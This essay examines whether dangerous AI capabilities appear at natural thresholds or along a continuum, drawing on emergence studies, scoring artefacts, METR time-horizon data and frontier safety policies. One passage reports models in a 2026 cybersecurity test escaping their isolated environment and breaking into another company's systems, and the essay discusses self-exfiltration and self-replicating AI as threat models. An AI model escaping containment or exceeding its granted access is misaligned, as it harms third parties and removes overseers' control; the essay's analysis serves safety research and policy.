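# Whether dangerous AI capabilities have natural thresholds or lie on a continuum

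## What would make a threshold natural?

Companies that build the most capable AI systems publish safety policies based on thresholds. They promise stricter safeguards once a model can do a certain dangerous thing, such as guiding a novice through producing a biological weapon. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies committed to setting thresholds for severe risks. People who study these policies disagree about whether such thresholds exist in the world or whether companies are drawing lines on a continuous scale of ability.

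A natural threshold is a point set by how something works, where behaviour on the two sides differs in kind. The boiling point of water is an example. At sea-level pressure water boils at about 100 °C, and the steam takes up some 1,600 times the volume of the liquid. At an altitude of 1,905 metres water boils at 93.4 °C, but the boiling point is fixed at any given pressure. A cut point is a line that people choose on a scale where nothing special happens at that exact place. Speed limits are cut points. The energy of a crash grows smoothly with speed, with no jump between 129 and 130 km/h, so the authorities had to choose a number. German speed limits are all multiples of 10 km/h, and many stretches of autobahn have no general limit.

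Earth scientists also distinguish natural thresholds from limits that people set. *Planetary Boundaries* (Rockström, Steffen and colleagues, 2009) uses "threshold" only for an intrinsic feature of a system, such as a level of warming beyond which an ice sheet melts. A "boundary" is a value that people set at a safe distance from the danger, so even where a natural threshold exists, someone has to decide how far from it the boundary should be. The paper's boundary for carbon dioxide is 350 parts per million, the bottom of a zone of uncertainty that runs up to 550. It also proposes boundaries for processes with no known global threshold, such as land clearance.

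For AI, the question arises about four abilities: helping with biological weapons, autonomous replication (a system obtaining resources and running more copies of itself without human help), self-exfiltration (a system copying itself to a computer outside its developer's control) and automating AI research.

### Four quantities

People who disagree about whether a dangerous ability arrives suddenly may be talking about different quantities: the resources that go into a model (chiefly training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it), the model's score on tests, its success in real use, or the harm that follows. Each quantity depends partly on the one before it, and any of these relationships can have a sharp jump while the others are smooth.

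Researchers still dispute whether abilities appear suddenly as models grow or whether the scoring makes them look sudden. Regulators have based thresholds on compute anyway, because it is easy to measure. The EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk in general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) treats such input-based thresholds as a supplementary rule of thumb, and separates what a system can do from how widely people deploy it and how far it transforms society.

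A large gain on a test can come with little or no measurable gain in real-world success. Carter Musheno's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), published by the Washington think tank CSIS, compares two results. In one study, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. In a laboratory trial with 153 participants and models from mid-2025, AI had no significant effect on whether people completed the multi-stage work. The trial was too small to rule out a modest effect, and the models are now old. Still, the contrast is large, and someone who looked only at the written protocols would have expected AI to help more in the laboratory.

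Harm can also change independently of a model's success rate. Suppose a model's advice raises a novice's chance of completing every step except buying the necessary DNA from 10% to 20% to 30% over three generations of models. If every supplier screens its orders perfectly, the harm stays at zero. If one supplier then stops screening, the harm jumps even though the model has not changed. Policies differ in which quantity their thresholds are based on. As *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out, OpenAI's "High" threshold for cyberattacks concerns what a model can do, whereas Google DeepMind's concerns how much additional harm to expect, so the same model can cross one without crossing the other.

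### Four shapes

A graph of one quantity against another can take several shapes, and only some of them contain a natural threshold.

| Shape | What happens | Example in numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Jump | The outcome goes from one value to another with nothing in between | A kilogram of water at sea-level pressure fills about 1 litre just below its boiling point and about 1,670 litres as steam just above it |
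| Critical point | Growth changes sign: a quantity dies away below the point and multiplies above it | 100 copies that each produce 0.9 new copies dwindle to fewer than 1 after 50 generations; at 1.1 new copies each, they become about 11,700 |
| Steep S-curve | The outcome changes slowly, then fast, then slowly again, without a break | A chess player rated 400 points below an opponent scores 9%; 200 below, 24%; level, 50%; 200 above, 76%; 400 above, 91% |
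| Even slope | Every equal step adds the same amount | Each doubling of compute adds 3 points to a test score: 40, 43, 46, 49 |

The critical point is the least intuitive of these. In epidemiology, it is where the reproduction number, the average number of people each infected person infects, equals 1. For AI, the equivalent is the average number of new copies that one running copy produces before it is shut down. Crossing 1 makes a difference in kind, but the difference emerges slowly. After one generation, 100 copies become 99 at a reproduction number of 0.99 and 101 at 1.01, and an observer would struggle to tell the two apart. After 50 generations, there are about 61 copies in the first case and 164 in the second. Given long enough, the first population dies out and the second grows until it runs out of some resource.

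### The rescaling test

Judging a threshold by eye is unreliable because scales for ability are mostly conventions. A testing body could space its points differently or give hard questions more weight, and the same models would then trace a different curve. One way to find the features that don't depend on the choice of scale is to imagine the graph on a rubber sheet and look for what survives any stretching or squeezing that doesn't tear or fold the sheet.

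The steepness of a curve depends on the scale used to measure ability. Let the outcome be y = f(x), where x measures ability, and let u = g(x) be a new scale, with g continuous and always increasing. Where both functions are smooth, the slope on the new scale is f′(x)/g′(x). Because g can be any such function, this slope can be made arbitrarily large or small wherever the curve rises. Choosing u = f(x) turns any continuous, always increasing curve into a straight line.

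Chess supplies a real case. Under the Elo system, which ranks players by points, a player who leads an opponent by d points has an expected score of

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

Plotted against d, E follows the S-curve in the table. But the odds, E/(1 − E), equal 10^(d/400), so each 400-point increase in d multiplies them by ten anywhere in the range. Plotted on a logarithmic scale, the odds form a straight line with no steep middle.

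A jump remains however the axes are stretched. If the outcome is 1 just below some point and 1,670 just above it, stretching the horizontal axis moves the point but leaves both values unchanged. Stretching the vertical axis changes the size of the gap but cannot close it. A change from shrinking to growing also remains, because no relabelling turns a population that is dying out into one that is multiplying. Mathematicians who study dynamical systems use a similar idea. They call a point a bifurcation when a small, smooth change in a system's settings produces a qualitative change in its behaviour, and they count two systems as qualitatively alike when continuous stretching turns one into the other.

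The stretching must be continuous, because a cutoff can make a steady change look like a jump. For example, an examiner who sets a pass mark of 60 creates an apparent jump from "fail" to "pass" in scores that rise steadily.

Measurement alone rarely shows whether a capability jumped or climbed very steeply, because developers release a limited number of models and the two look the same between releases. Someone who claims a natural threshold should therefore explain what changes at that point and why it changes there and nowhere else. Toner (2026), who works on AI policy, similarly asks people who predict a "phase change" from artificial general intelligence (AGI, loosely AI that matches people across most mental work) to name the milestone they expect to trigger the change and explain why it would.

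A threshold that passes the test can still disappear when conditions change. Ethane boils at ordinary pressures, but above 48.72 bar, heating turns it gradually from a dense fluid into a thin one without boiling. A threshold in AI could likewise exist under some conditions, such as poor computer security, but not under others.

Steepness still matters, but a claim of steepness needs a scale that matters for its own sake. For policy that scale is calendar time, because safeguards take time to build and calendar time can't be rescaled. *AI can suddenly become dangerous despite gradual progress*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses chess to argue that steady progress can bring sudden results. Engines improved by about 50 Elo points a year. In 2000 a grandmaster could expect to win 90% of games against a computer, and ten years later to lose 90%. These figures are not quite consistent, since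 on the formula above a swing from 90% to 10% takes about 763 points, or some 15 years at that pace. Either way, the change in this standard example of sudden arrival took a decade or more, which would be ample warning for anyone who needed to install a safeguard.

The post's other example is faster. It says AI coding tools went from "somewhat useful" to revolutionary in nine months, between February and November 2025. This is an impression of usefulness, not a measurement, but it shows why the speed of the change matters. If a safeguard needs twelve months of lead time and an ability goes from occasional to reliable in nine, a developer who starts work at the first occasional successes finishes three months late. If the same change took fifteen years, the developer could wait until the middle of the curve and still finish in time.

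### Thresholds in safety policy

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) sorts the thresholds in AI policy by what they measure. A capability threshold is a stated level of AI ability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards. A risk threshold is a stated level of probability and severity of harm that somebody judges too high. Older industries have set numerical risk thresholds. In US aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Britain's nuclear regulator treats a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. These figures are all round powers of ten, plainly chosen as cut points.

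Koessler and her co-authors think risk thresholds are more principled than capability thresholds, since harm is what people care about, but they consider estimates of AI risk too unreliable to base many decisions on. They recommend that a company first state how much risk it will accept, then trace the pathways from capability to harm to find the level of capability at which risk would exceed that limit. The company should rely mainly on the resulting capability threshold for day-to-day decisions. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), an issue brief from an industry body, likewise describes capability thresholds as the most common type and as a compromise between what is easy to measure and what matters.

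Most companies' policies still omit the step from risk to capability or leave it vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives OpenAI partial credit for defining severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. But it finds no explicit link between that definition and the company's capability thresholds. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), definitions across the field remain largely qualitative or capability-based.

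A threshold gets its force from the promise attached to it. In a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, Holden Karnofsky calls this an if-then commitment: if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay deployment or development if they are not ready. In his example, the capability is advising a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. He suggests that this person might have a college education but no deep expertise, $50,000 and six months, and that a "substantial chance" might mean one above 10%. A company whose model had this capability could release it only in settings where a determined person would reliably fail to extract such advice, and would have to store it where terrorists would be highly unlikely to steal it.

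No laboratory can run that experiment, since it would mean making the weapon. Evaluators set easier tasks instead, and a model that fails them is presumably some way from having the dangerous capability. Karnofsky suggests triggering the safeguards when tests show that the capability is near, which leaves a buffer. He uses the term "tripwire capabilities", but it helps to separate a capability from the evidence for it. In the narrower sense, a tripwire is an observable sign, agreed in advance, that triggers a set response. For example, a score on a biology test can be a tripwire for the ability to guide a novice to a weapon, which nobody observes directly.

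His example contains at least four cut points (the education, the money, the months and the 10%). A later Carnegie Endowment piece (2024) on choosing tripwires lists the ability to "dramatically accelerate" AI research as a candidate, but doesn't specify how much acceleration counts as dramatic. Neither example settles whether the capability it describes has a natural threshold.

### States, lines and the ground between

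Some writers think that AI has qualitative states and that the important thing is to identify them. In her newsletter Planned Obsolescence (January 2026), Ajeya Cotra proposes one, a self-sufficient AI population: AI systems, together with the chips, power plants and robots that sustain them, that could go on copying themselves indefinitely if every human died. In the table's terms this is a critical point, because the population dies out if its machinery wears out faster than the systems can replace it, and otherwise persists and grows. Cotra expects an ambiguous period in which people still do odd jobs throughout the supply chain and nobody knows how replaceable they are. That ambiguity need not count against the threshold, just as a disease having a reproduction number close to 1 doesn't count against the threshold for an epidemic. But tests of a model alone could not locate the milestone,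 because it depends on how widely people deploy AI and robots as well as on what any model can do. Cotra also warns against waiting for it before putting safeguards in place.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan take the opposite view in *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), arguing that no level of capability will bring sudden impacts. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, whose explosion left no doubt that its builders had succeeded and had immediate consequences. AI takes effect only as people adopt it, and adopting electricity and computing took decades. On loss of control, they distinguish a system's capability from its power, which depends on the environment in which people let it operate. If people decide how much power to give a system, no level of capability by itself makes control impossible, and any capability threshold is arbitrary.

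The distinction is useful, but a later incident somewhat weakens the claim that people decide how much power an AI system has. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into systems at Hugging Face, another AI company. According to Musheno, they got out by exploiting a previously unknown vulnerability, so their designers had not given them that reach. The incident does not establish that there is a critical level of ability beyond which control fails. Kapoor and Narayanan do allow an exception to their general view. They think AI systems that improve their own successors might produce discontinuities, and they want early warning of this.

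An intermediate view is that underlying skill rises smoothly while particular consequences may not. Musheno pictures a ladder and a gate. Money, materials, expertise and access are rungs that a person may already have, and AI adds more, a few at a time. The gate is the height at which a given harm becomes feasible for that person, so a novice and a state laboratory reach it at different levels of AI ability. The LessWrong post goes further, suggesting that self-exfiltration, virus design, persuasion and AI research could be pieces of one puzzle, harmless until the last is in place. If a catastrophe did need every piece, the last small advance would matter far more than its size suggests. The post mostly assumes that the pieces arrive close together because they all track general intelligence, but it concedes that they might not.

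The chess curve in that post fails the rescaling test, so it cannot support a natural threshold, though it can support a worry about speed. Musheno's gate might pass if a missing ingredient makes the harm strictly impossible, but not if each added step only improves the odds. This has to be worked out separately for each capability. An AI system's ability to copy itself could have a critical point even if its ability to help a trained virologist improves steadily.

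## Do abilities appear suddenly, or does the scoring make them look sudden?

One argument for natural thresholds applies to every capability. Around 2020, researchers began to notice that language models acquired some abilities abruptly as they grew, with no sign of them in smaller models. If dangerous abilities appear the same way, a company could test a model, find nothing worrying, and then train a somewhat larger one that is dangerous.

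### Abilities that small models lack

Researchers usually call this pattern emergence. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the trend from the smaller ones. Performance stays close to random guessing up to a certain scale, then climbs well above chance. Wei and colleagues compare this to a phase transition in physics, such as boiling.

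"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" (2022) took its examples from earlier experiments. OpenAI trained GPT-3 (2020) in several sizes, measured in parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, the smaller versions scored close to zero, and the score jumped at 13 billion parameters. Scores for Google's LaMDA models jumped similarly at 68 billion. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

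This pattern can mislead experts. GPT-3 did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suspected that the model's design was the cause and suggested trying a different one at a similar size. Google later beat chance with PaLM, which had the same basic design as GPT-3 but 540 billion parameters. Training PaLM took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly eight times as many as GPT-3 and a quarter of the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

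Better training data can bring out an ability in a smaller model, and Wei and colleagues did not claim that each ability appears at a fixed scale. They did suggest that some abilities might need a minimum model size, because a problem that takes a certain number of sequential steps may need a model with a matching number of layers (the stages through which a model passes its input).

Wei and colleagues also saw that scoring might partly explain the jumps. On six tests from BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200, the probability that small models gave to the right answers rose with model size, even while their scores stayed near chance. But this did not let anyone predict when the scores would rise. Wei and colleagues did not think that a lack of partial credit could explain everything, because jumps also occurred on multiple-choice tests.

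### How scoring turns a slope into a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, worked the scoring explanation out mathematically. A language model writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a short piece of text such as a word, part of a word or a few digits. A model's loss is its average error in predicting the next token, and it falls smoothly as models grow. In the paper's simplest version,

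loss = (N/c)^α,

where N is the number of parameters, c is a positive constant and α is a negative number. The probability of getting one token right is then p = e^(−loss), which rises smoothly. Suppose that an answer is L tokens long, that the examiner gives credit only if every token is right, and that each token succeeds or fails independently of the others. Then

chance of a fully correct answer ≈ p^L.

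Here is what happens as p rises in even steps:

| Chance that each token is right (p) | 1-token answer fully right | 5-token answer fully right | 30-token answer fully right | Average number of wrong tokens in 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 70% | 17% | 0.002% | 9 |
| 0.75 | 75% | 24% | 0.02% | 7.5 |
| 0.80 | 80% | 33% | 0.1% | 6 |
| 0.85 | 85% | 44% | 0.8% | 4.5 |
| 0.90 | 90% | 59% | 4% | 3 |
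| 0.95 | 95% | 77% | 21% | 1.5 |
| 1.00 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 |

For 30-token answers, success stays below 1% for most of the table and then rises from 4% to 100% in two steps, although p increases evenly throughout. The number of wrong tokens also falls evenly.

Where the jump appears depends on the length of the answer. The success rate passes 50% when per-token accuracy p reaches 0.87 for a five-token answer and 0.98 for a thirty-token answer. The arithmetic results fit this pattern: GPT-3 managed three-digit sums at 13 billion parameters but needed 175 billion for sums with four or five digits. Because the jump moves when the questions get longer, it is unlikely to be a natural threshold in the ability to add. It also fails the rescaling test, because for an answer of L tokens, p^L is a continuous, always increasing function of p and so only stretches the axis.

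A small test makes the curve look even sharper. At p = 0.80, a model gets about one 30-token answer in 800 fully right. On a test with 100 questions, it would score zero about 88% of the time and appear to lack the ability.

Multiple-choice tests can also make gradual improvement look sudden, because they give credit only when the model gives the right option the highest probability. On a question with two options, a rise in that probability from 49% to 51% changes the score from 0 to 1.

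The independence assumption is false, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge. Errors often occur together, for instance when a model misreads the whole question, which means long answers succeed more often than the table suggests. The real curve would be gentler, but it could still have a long flat stretch followed by a fast rise.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether scoring makes abilities look sudden, using four GPT-3 models with between 350 million and 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. When the researchers counted only perfect answers, the ability to produce answers of four or five digits seemed to appear suddenly in the largest models. When they rescored the same answers by how many token edits it would take to correct them, performance improved smoothly with size. They also generated more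 test questions and found that even the smallest model got more answers exactly right than would be expected by chance.

Next they looked at the abilities that other researchers had called emergent on BIG-Bench. More than 92% of these claims relied on two of its 39 main scoring methods, exact match and multiple choice. That share could partly reflect how often people use those two methods, so a rescoring of LaMDA's answers is better evidence. LaMDA's apparent jumps disappeared when the researchers rescored those tasks with the Brier score, which measures the squared gap between the probabilities a model gives and the correct answer.

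The researchers also deliberately produced jumps in image-processing networks, where they knew of no earlier reports of any. One family of small networks compressed and rebuilt photographs, and their error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When the researchers counted a photograph as rebuilt only if its error was below a cutoff, the ability seemed to appear suddenly.

Schaeffer and colleagues claimed only that the published examples of emergence were probably products of the scoring, not that emergence is impossible. Their argument also has a practical limit, because all-or-nothing scoring is sometimes the right kind. If one wrong character stops a malicious program from running, its author needs a perfect answer, and fewer mistakes are of little use. The same multiplication applies to long tasks with many steps. So the derivation removes the natural threshold, but useful success still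 rises late and fast. Counting mistakes, or measuring p directly, gives a developer earlier warning of that rise than counting complete successes on a short test.

### Jumps that survive better scoring

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found two tests where a continuous measure did not turn the jump back into a slope, which suggests that scoring doesn't explain every case. They trained more than 30 models, with between 300 million and 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and plotted scores on 12 tests against loss on the training text. Models with the same loss got about the same scores, whatever their size. On eight tests, scores rose from the start. On the other four (MMLU, a Chinese equivalent called C-Eval, and a set of mathematical word problems in each language), scores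 stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then climbed gradually.

On MMLU and C-Eval, the tipping point remained when Du and colleagues measured the probability of the correct option. The Brier score, where lower is better, did improve before the loss reached 2.2, but they argue that this was not learning. On a four-option test, a model that always gives option A a probability of 100% scores 1.5 on average, while one that always gives each option 25% scores 0.75. Neither has learned anything about the questions, so only a score below 0.75 counts as progress. Du and colleagues make the same objection to Schaeffer and colleagues' rescoring of LaMDA. If Schaeffer and colleagues divided their Brier scores by the number of options, as Du and colleagues suspect, only the largest LaMDA model beat chance on the four tasks shown.

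The resulting graph has a kink where a flat line starts to slope upwards. A truly flat line stays flat however the axes are stretched, so such a kink would pass the rescaling test. But it is hard to know that the line is flat. The version of C-Eval that Du and colleagues used has 1,346 questions, which gives a standard error of about 1.2 percentage points for a model that guesses. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, which gives a standard error of about 0.4 points. Slower progress could go undetected within those margins. On the mathematical problems, they counted only exact answers, so the multiplication in the table could explain the flat stretch there. The figure of 2.2 also depends on the training text and on how the developers divide it into tokens. Du and colleagues do not promise that larger models will have further tipping points.

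Most graphs of ability against size show one model at each size, so they don't show how much results vary by chance. A training run starts from random weights and takes its data in random order, both set by a number called the seed. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained many copies of the same small model with different seeds. In their main experiment, they trained 200 models at each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers.

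At many sizes the results fell into two clusters, with some models adding the longer numbers well and others failing. As the models grew, the share that succeeded rose mostly gradually, while the most common result jumped from failure to success. For example, suppose a failed run scores 0 and a successful one scores 90, and the chance of success at four increasing sizes is 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%. The average score rises evenly, from 18 to 36 to 54 to 72, while the most common score is 0 at the two smaller sizes and 90 at the two larger ones. A developer who trains one model at each size might see scores of 0, 0, 90, 90 or, with different luck, 0, 90, 0, 90.

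The two clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous measure, the largest loss on any token in each answer, so all-or-nothing scoring had not created them. It seems that only the successful models had learned a general method of addition.

They did find one abrupt change across sizes. No model at the smallest sizes could add the longer numbers, and with width held fixed, the cluster of successful runs appeared once models had three layers. In a related experiment, one-layer models learned to count through sequences of up to 30 numbers almost perfectly, but all of them failed at 60, regardless of width. This looks like a natural threshold set by the model's structure, of the kind Wei and colleagues had suggested. But the minimum size for addition was smaller than the size at which most runs succeeded, so anyone who waited for the visible jump would have placed the threshold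 too high.

The researchers could not afford to train large language models hundreds of times, so they imitated the process with models from Alibaba's open Qwen2.5 family. They replaced parts of the final layers with random numbers and continued training on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. They did this 80 times for each data mix, though the paper's appendix gives 20 for some runs of the larger model. With 5% MMLU questions, most copies of the half-billion-parameter model scored close to zero. At 10%, some stayed near zero while others scored 25% or more. Above 20%, all 80 copies scored around 25% or better. The 1.5-billion-parameter model reached that level consistently at 10%.

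Again the clusters remained under a continuous measure, and they were very unlikely to have come from a single group (p < 0.001). But guessing scores 25% on MMLU, and many of the "successful" copies had learned little more than to answer with a valid option. Zhao and colleagues attribute the jumps that others have seen on MMLU to this same step of learning the format, which could explain part of the tipping point that Du and colleagues found. This would be a serious source of error in safety testing, because a model may have dangerous knowledge for some time before it can show it on the test.

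Averages over runs can also jump. In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained 80 small models per setting to turn statements into questions. The practice examples fitted two rules. One rule moves the first auxiliary verb to the front, and the other moves the main clause's auxiliary, which is correct in English. When sentences that favour the correct rule reached 10% of another part of the training data, the average score on new sentences jumped from near 0 to about 80%. Some of the models in that average still followed the wrong rule.

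### What changes inside the model

Zhao and colleagues compared models at the end of training. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for when an ability appears during training. They studied Pythia, a family of open language models whose developers saved copies throughout training. They used five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten training runs per size, each from a different random seed. The tasks were simple, such as repeating a string of text, continuing a numbered list or working out which of two people in a sentence received something.

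Within a run, the probability of the right next token stayed very low, then jumped between one saved copy of the model and the next, usually 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000. The timing of the jump varied between random seeds. Larger models acquired the abilities earlier on average and more reliably. Some of the smaller models never learned to repeat the string, but all ten models did at both 160 million and 410 million parameters.

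The jump on the repetition task coincided with a change in the model's attention heads, the small units that select which earlier tokens it uses. Before the jump, the relevant heads spread their attention almost evenly over the text. Afterwards, one head attended to the previous token and another to the place in the earlier string that the model had to copy, and the task required both heads.

To check that this caused the improvement, Baherwani and colleagues copied the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the version saved just after the jump into the one saved just before it. The earlier version then recovered most of the later one's performance. So it already had most of the other mechanisms it needed, but it wasn't yet attending to the right parts of the input.

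Supporting a claim of a natural threshold requires this kind of explanation, but it doesn't prove a jump in the strict sense. Training changes a model's weights in small steps, so saving copies of the model more often would probably reveal a very steep climb. The evidence for a difference in kind is that the model solves the problem by a mechanism it lacked before.

An experiment on an artificial task showed why models can train for a long time before improving. The researchers trained small models to predict a string of 16 bits, each of which depended on three bits of an earlier string. The loss stayed level for long stretches and dropped each time the attention heads found the right bits for another position. When the researchers nudged attention towards the right places from the start, the models learned smoothly and almost at once. On another task, longer inputs lengthened the level period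 even though the rule stayed the same. With the longest inputs, models made no progress in 10,000 training steps, but the same nudge let them learn immediately. A model whose score isn't improving may therefore lack only one piece of the ability.

### From single skills to dangerous capabilities

Most of the evidence for sharp changes comes from models far smaller than those that safety policies address. Zhao and colleagues studied addition in models that each fit on a single processor. Baherwani and colleagues used models with fewer than a billion parameters and consider it an open question whether their findings extend to larger models and more sophisticated abilities. None of these experiments tested AI agents that use tools and work through long tasks, as a system would have to do to replicate itself or carry out research.

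GPT-3 and PaLM were frontier models in their time, but the evidence from them generally comes from one training run at each size. The two largest PaLM models differed about tenfold in training compute. Across a gap that large, a sudden jump looks the same as a steep but gradual rise, and a single run can't show how much of the result was due to chance. Repeating a frontier training run hundreds of times would settle the matter but would cost far too much.

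Some of the small-scale findings probably carry over to larger models. In these experiments, luck mattered most for skills a model of a given size could only just learn, and it mattered less as models grew. If that holds at the frontier, the largest models will be reliable at old skills but unpredictable at the hardest ones they can manage, which are the ones safety tests are designed to detect. A company could train the same design twice with the same compute and get a dangerous skill only the second time. A negative test result for the first model would be weak evidence about the second, and both models would fall on the same side of any threshold based on compute.

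Broad capabilities draw on many skills, unlike the tasks in these experiments. The evidence shows sharp jumps in one skill during one training run, while averages over many skills or many runs are mostly smooth, with exceptions such as the grammar experiment. Baherwani and colleagues favour the view that a model learns many small skills abruptly and at different times, which together produce the steady fall in loss. On a test that drew equally on 1,000 skills, each new skill would add a tenth of a percentage point to the score. Even a score for a single skill is partly an average, because the same Pythia model learned to copy different strings at different points in training.

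Suppose instead that a capability needs ten skills at once, and that a given model has each skill with the same independent probability. If that probability is 80%, about 11% of models have all ten. At 90% the figure is 35%, and at 99% it is 90%. Over many training runs, the share of models with the capability rises steeply but without a break, but in any one run the capability is missing until the model gains the tenth skill. The LessWrong post that compared dangerous abilities to pieces of a puzzle suggested a similar idea.

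In most real tasks, a person can supply a skill that the model lacks, and the model may be able to look up the answer, use another program or try again. Each of these makes the capability appear more gradually. A sudden dangerous capability is therefore most plausible where success depends on one skill that nothing else can replace. Researchers have to show whether such a skill exists for each capability.

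## How long does a model take to go from occasional to reliable success?

Most dangerous acts require a long chain of steps. Someone who breaks into a company's network has to find a way in, steal passwords and move from machine to machine, and one uncorrected mistake can end the attempt. As a model gets better at individual steps, its success on the whole chain goes from rare to routine. The number of months this change takes matters because safeguards take time to build.

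### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has published the longest series of measurements. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) proposes rating a model by the length of task it can complete, measured by the time a skilled person needs. According to METR's post on the paper (2025), AI agents often have more trouble stringing actions together than with any single step, so longer tasks are usually harder for them.

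By early 2026 METR's suite had 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. METR paid professionals to do most of the tasks and averaged their times, and it used estimates for the rest. Each model attempts each task several times, and every attempt counts as a pass or a fail. METR (2026) then fits a curve to the results, which simplifies to

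p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, and h and β are numbers fitted separately for each model. When t equals h, p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Setting p to 80% and solving for t gives

80% time horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β).

The curve is smooth, and both percentages are cut points.

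On METR's original suite, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. The first is about 11 times the second, or 3.4 doublings. METR (2026) found that horizons have doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. If both horizons double every four months, a model that succeeds 80% of the time at a given task length comes about 14 months after one that succeeds half the time. The gap is 10 months at 89 days per doubling and 22 months at 196 days.

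If "occasional" means 20% success rather than 50%, reaching 80% takes twice as long, because the curve is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale. At one doubling every four months, that is about 27 months.

### Why the gap may be shorter

Several problems with the data make the curve too flat and exaggerate the gap. Models occasionally fail very easy tasks, and the formula can fit those failures only by flattening the whole curve. METR tested this on Claude Opus 4.6, the successor to Opus 4.5, by counting every task shorter than 15 minutes as a pass. The model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, and its 80% horizon almost doubled to more than 2 hours.

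Errors in the task lengths have a similar effect. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that took eight hours or more, and only 80% of its estimates were within a factor of four of the true length. Opus 4.6's two horizons differed by a factor of about 10 in the original fit, and by a factor of 5 to 6 after METR adjusted for this noise. METR predicted results on unseen tasks best when it gave every model the same slope. With that slope, the factor for Opus 4.6 is 5.2, or a gap of a little under ten months. The figures for Opus 4.5 also predate a March 2026 correction of a mistake that had slightly flattened all the curves.

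Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable Anthropic model that METR added in May 2026, had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. The ratio is again at least 5.2, so the gap is at least nine and a half months. But METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, and the suite had no task longer than 30 hours. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates the model's 80% horizon at about four hours, which would shorten the minimum gap to eight months.

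Past releases provide a check that doesn't require a doubling time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a 50% horizon of about an hour. By February 2026, Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. So on tasks that take a person about an hour, models went from succeeding half the time to succeeding 80% of the time in a year at most.

The gap may also vary with task length. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed METR's data from 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling of task length adds the same difficulty. He found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, while difficulty rose steadily outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A forecast that treats every doubling as equally hard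 would underestimate how quickly AI makes the first increase and overestimate how quickly it makes the second.

*METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's November 2026 update added much longer and more open-ended tasks to its suite, and that some abilities were still improving exponentially. The update itself, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also describes those capabilities as getting harder to measure.

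### One task or many

All these figures are averages over tasks, and a model's success rate on a single task can change much faster. METR looked at how OpenAI's GPT-5 did on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, close to its 50% horizon at the time. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. So a 50% success rate partly reflects a mix of tasks the model can do and tasks it can't, rather than an even chance on each.

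For example, suppose models learn ten tasks of equal length. They start on a new task every two months, and their success rate on each one takes three months to rise from zero to 100%. The average success rate across all ten takes 21 months to rise that far, but a developer who is worried about one of the tasks gets only three months. Test scores were smoother than the single skills behind them for the same reason.

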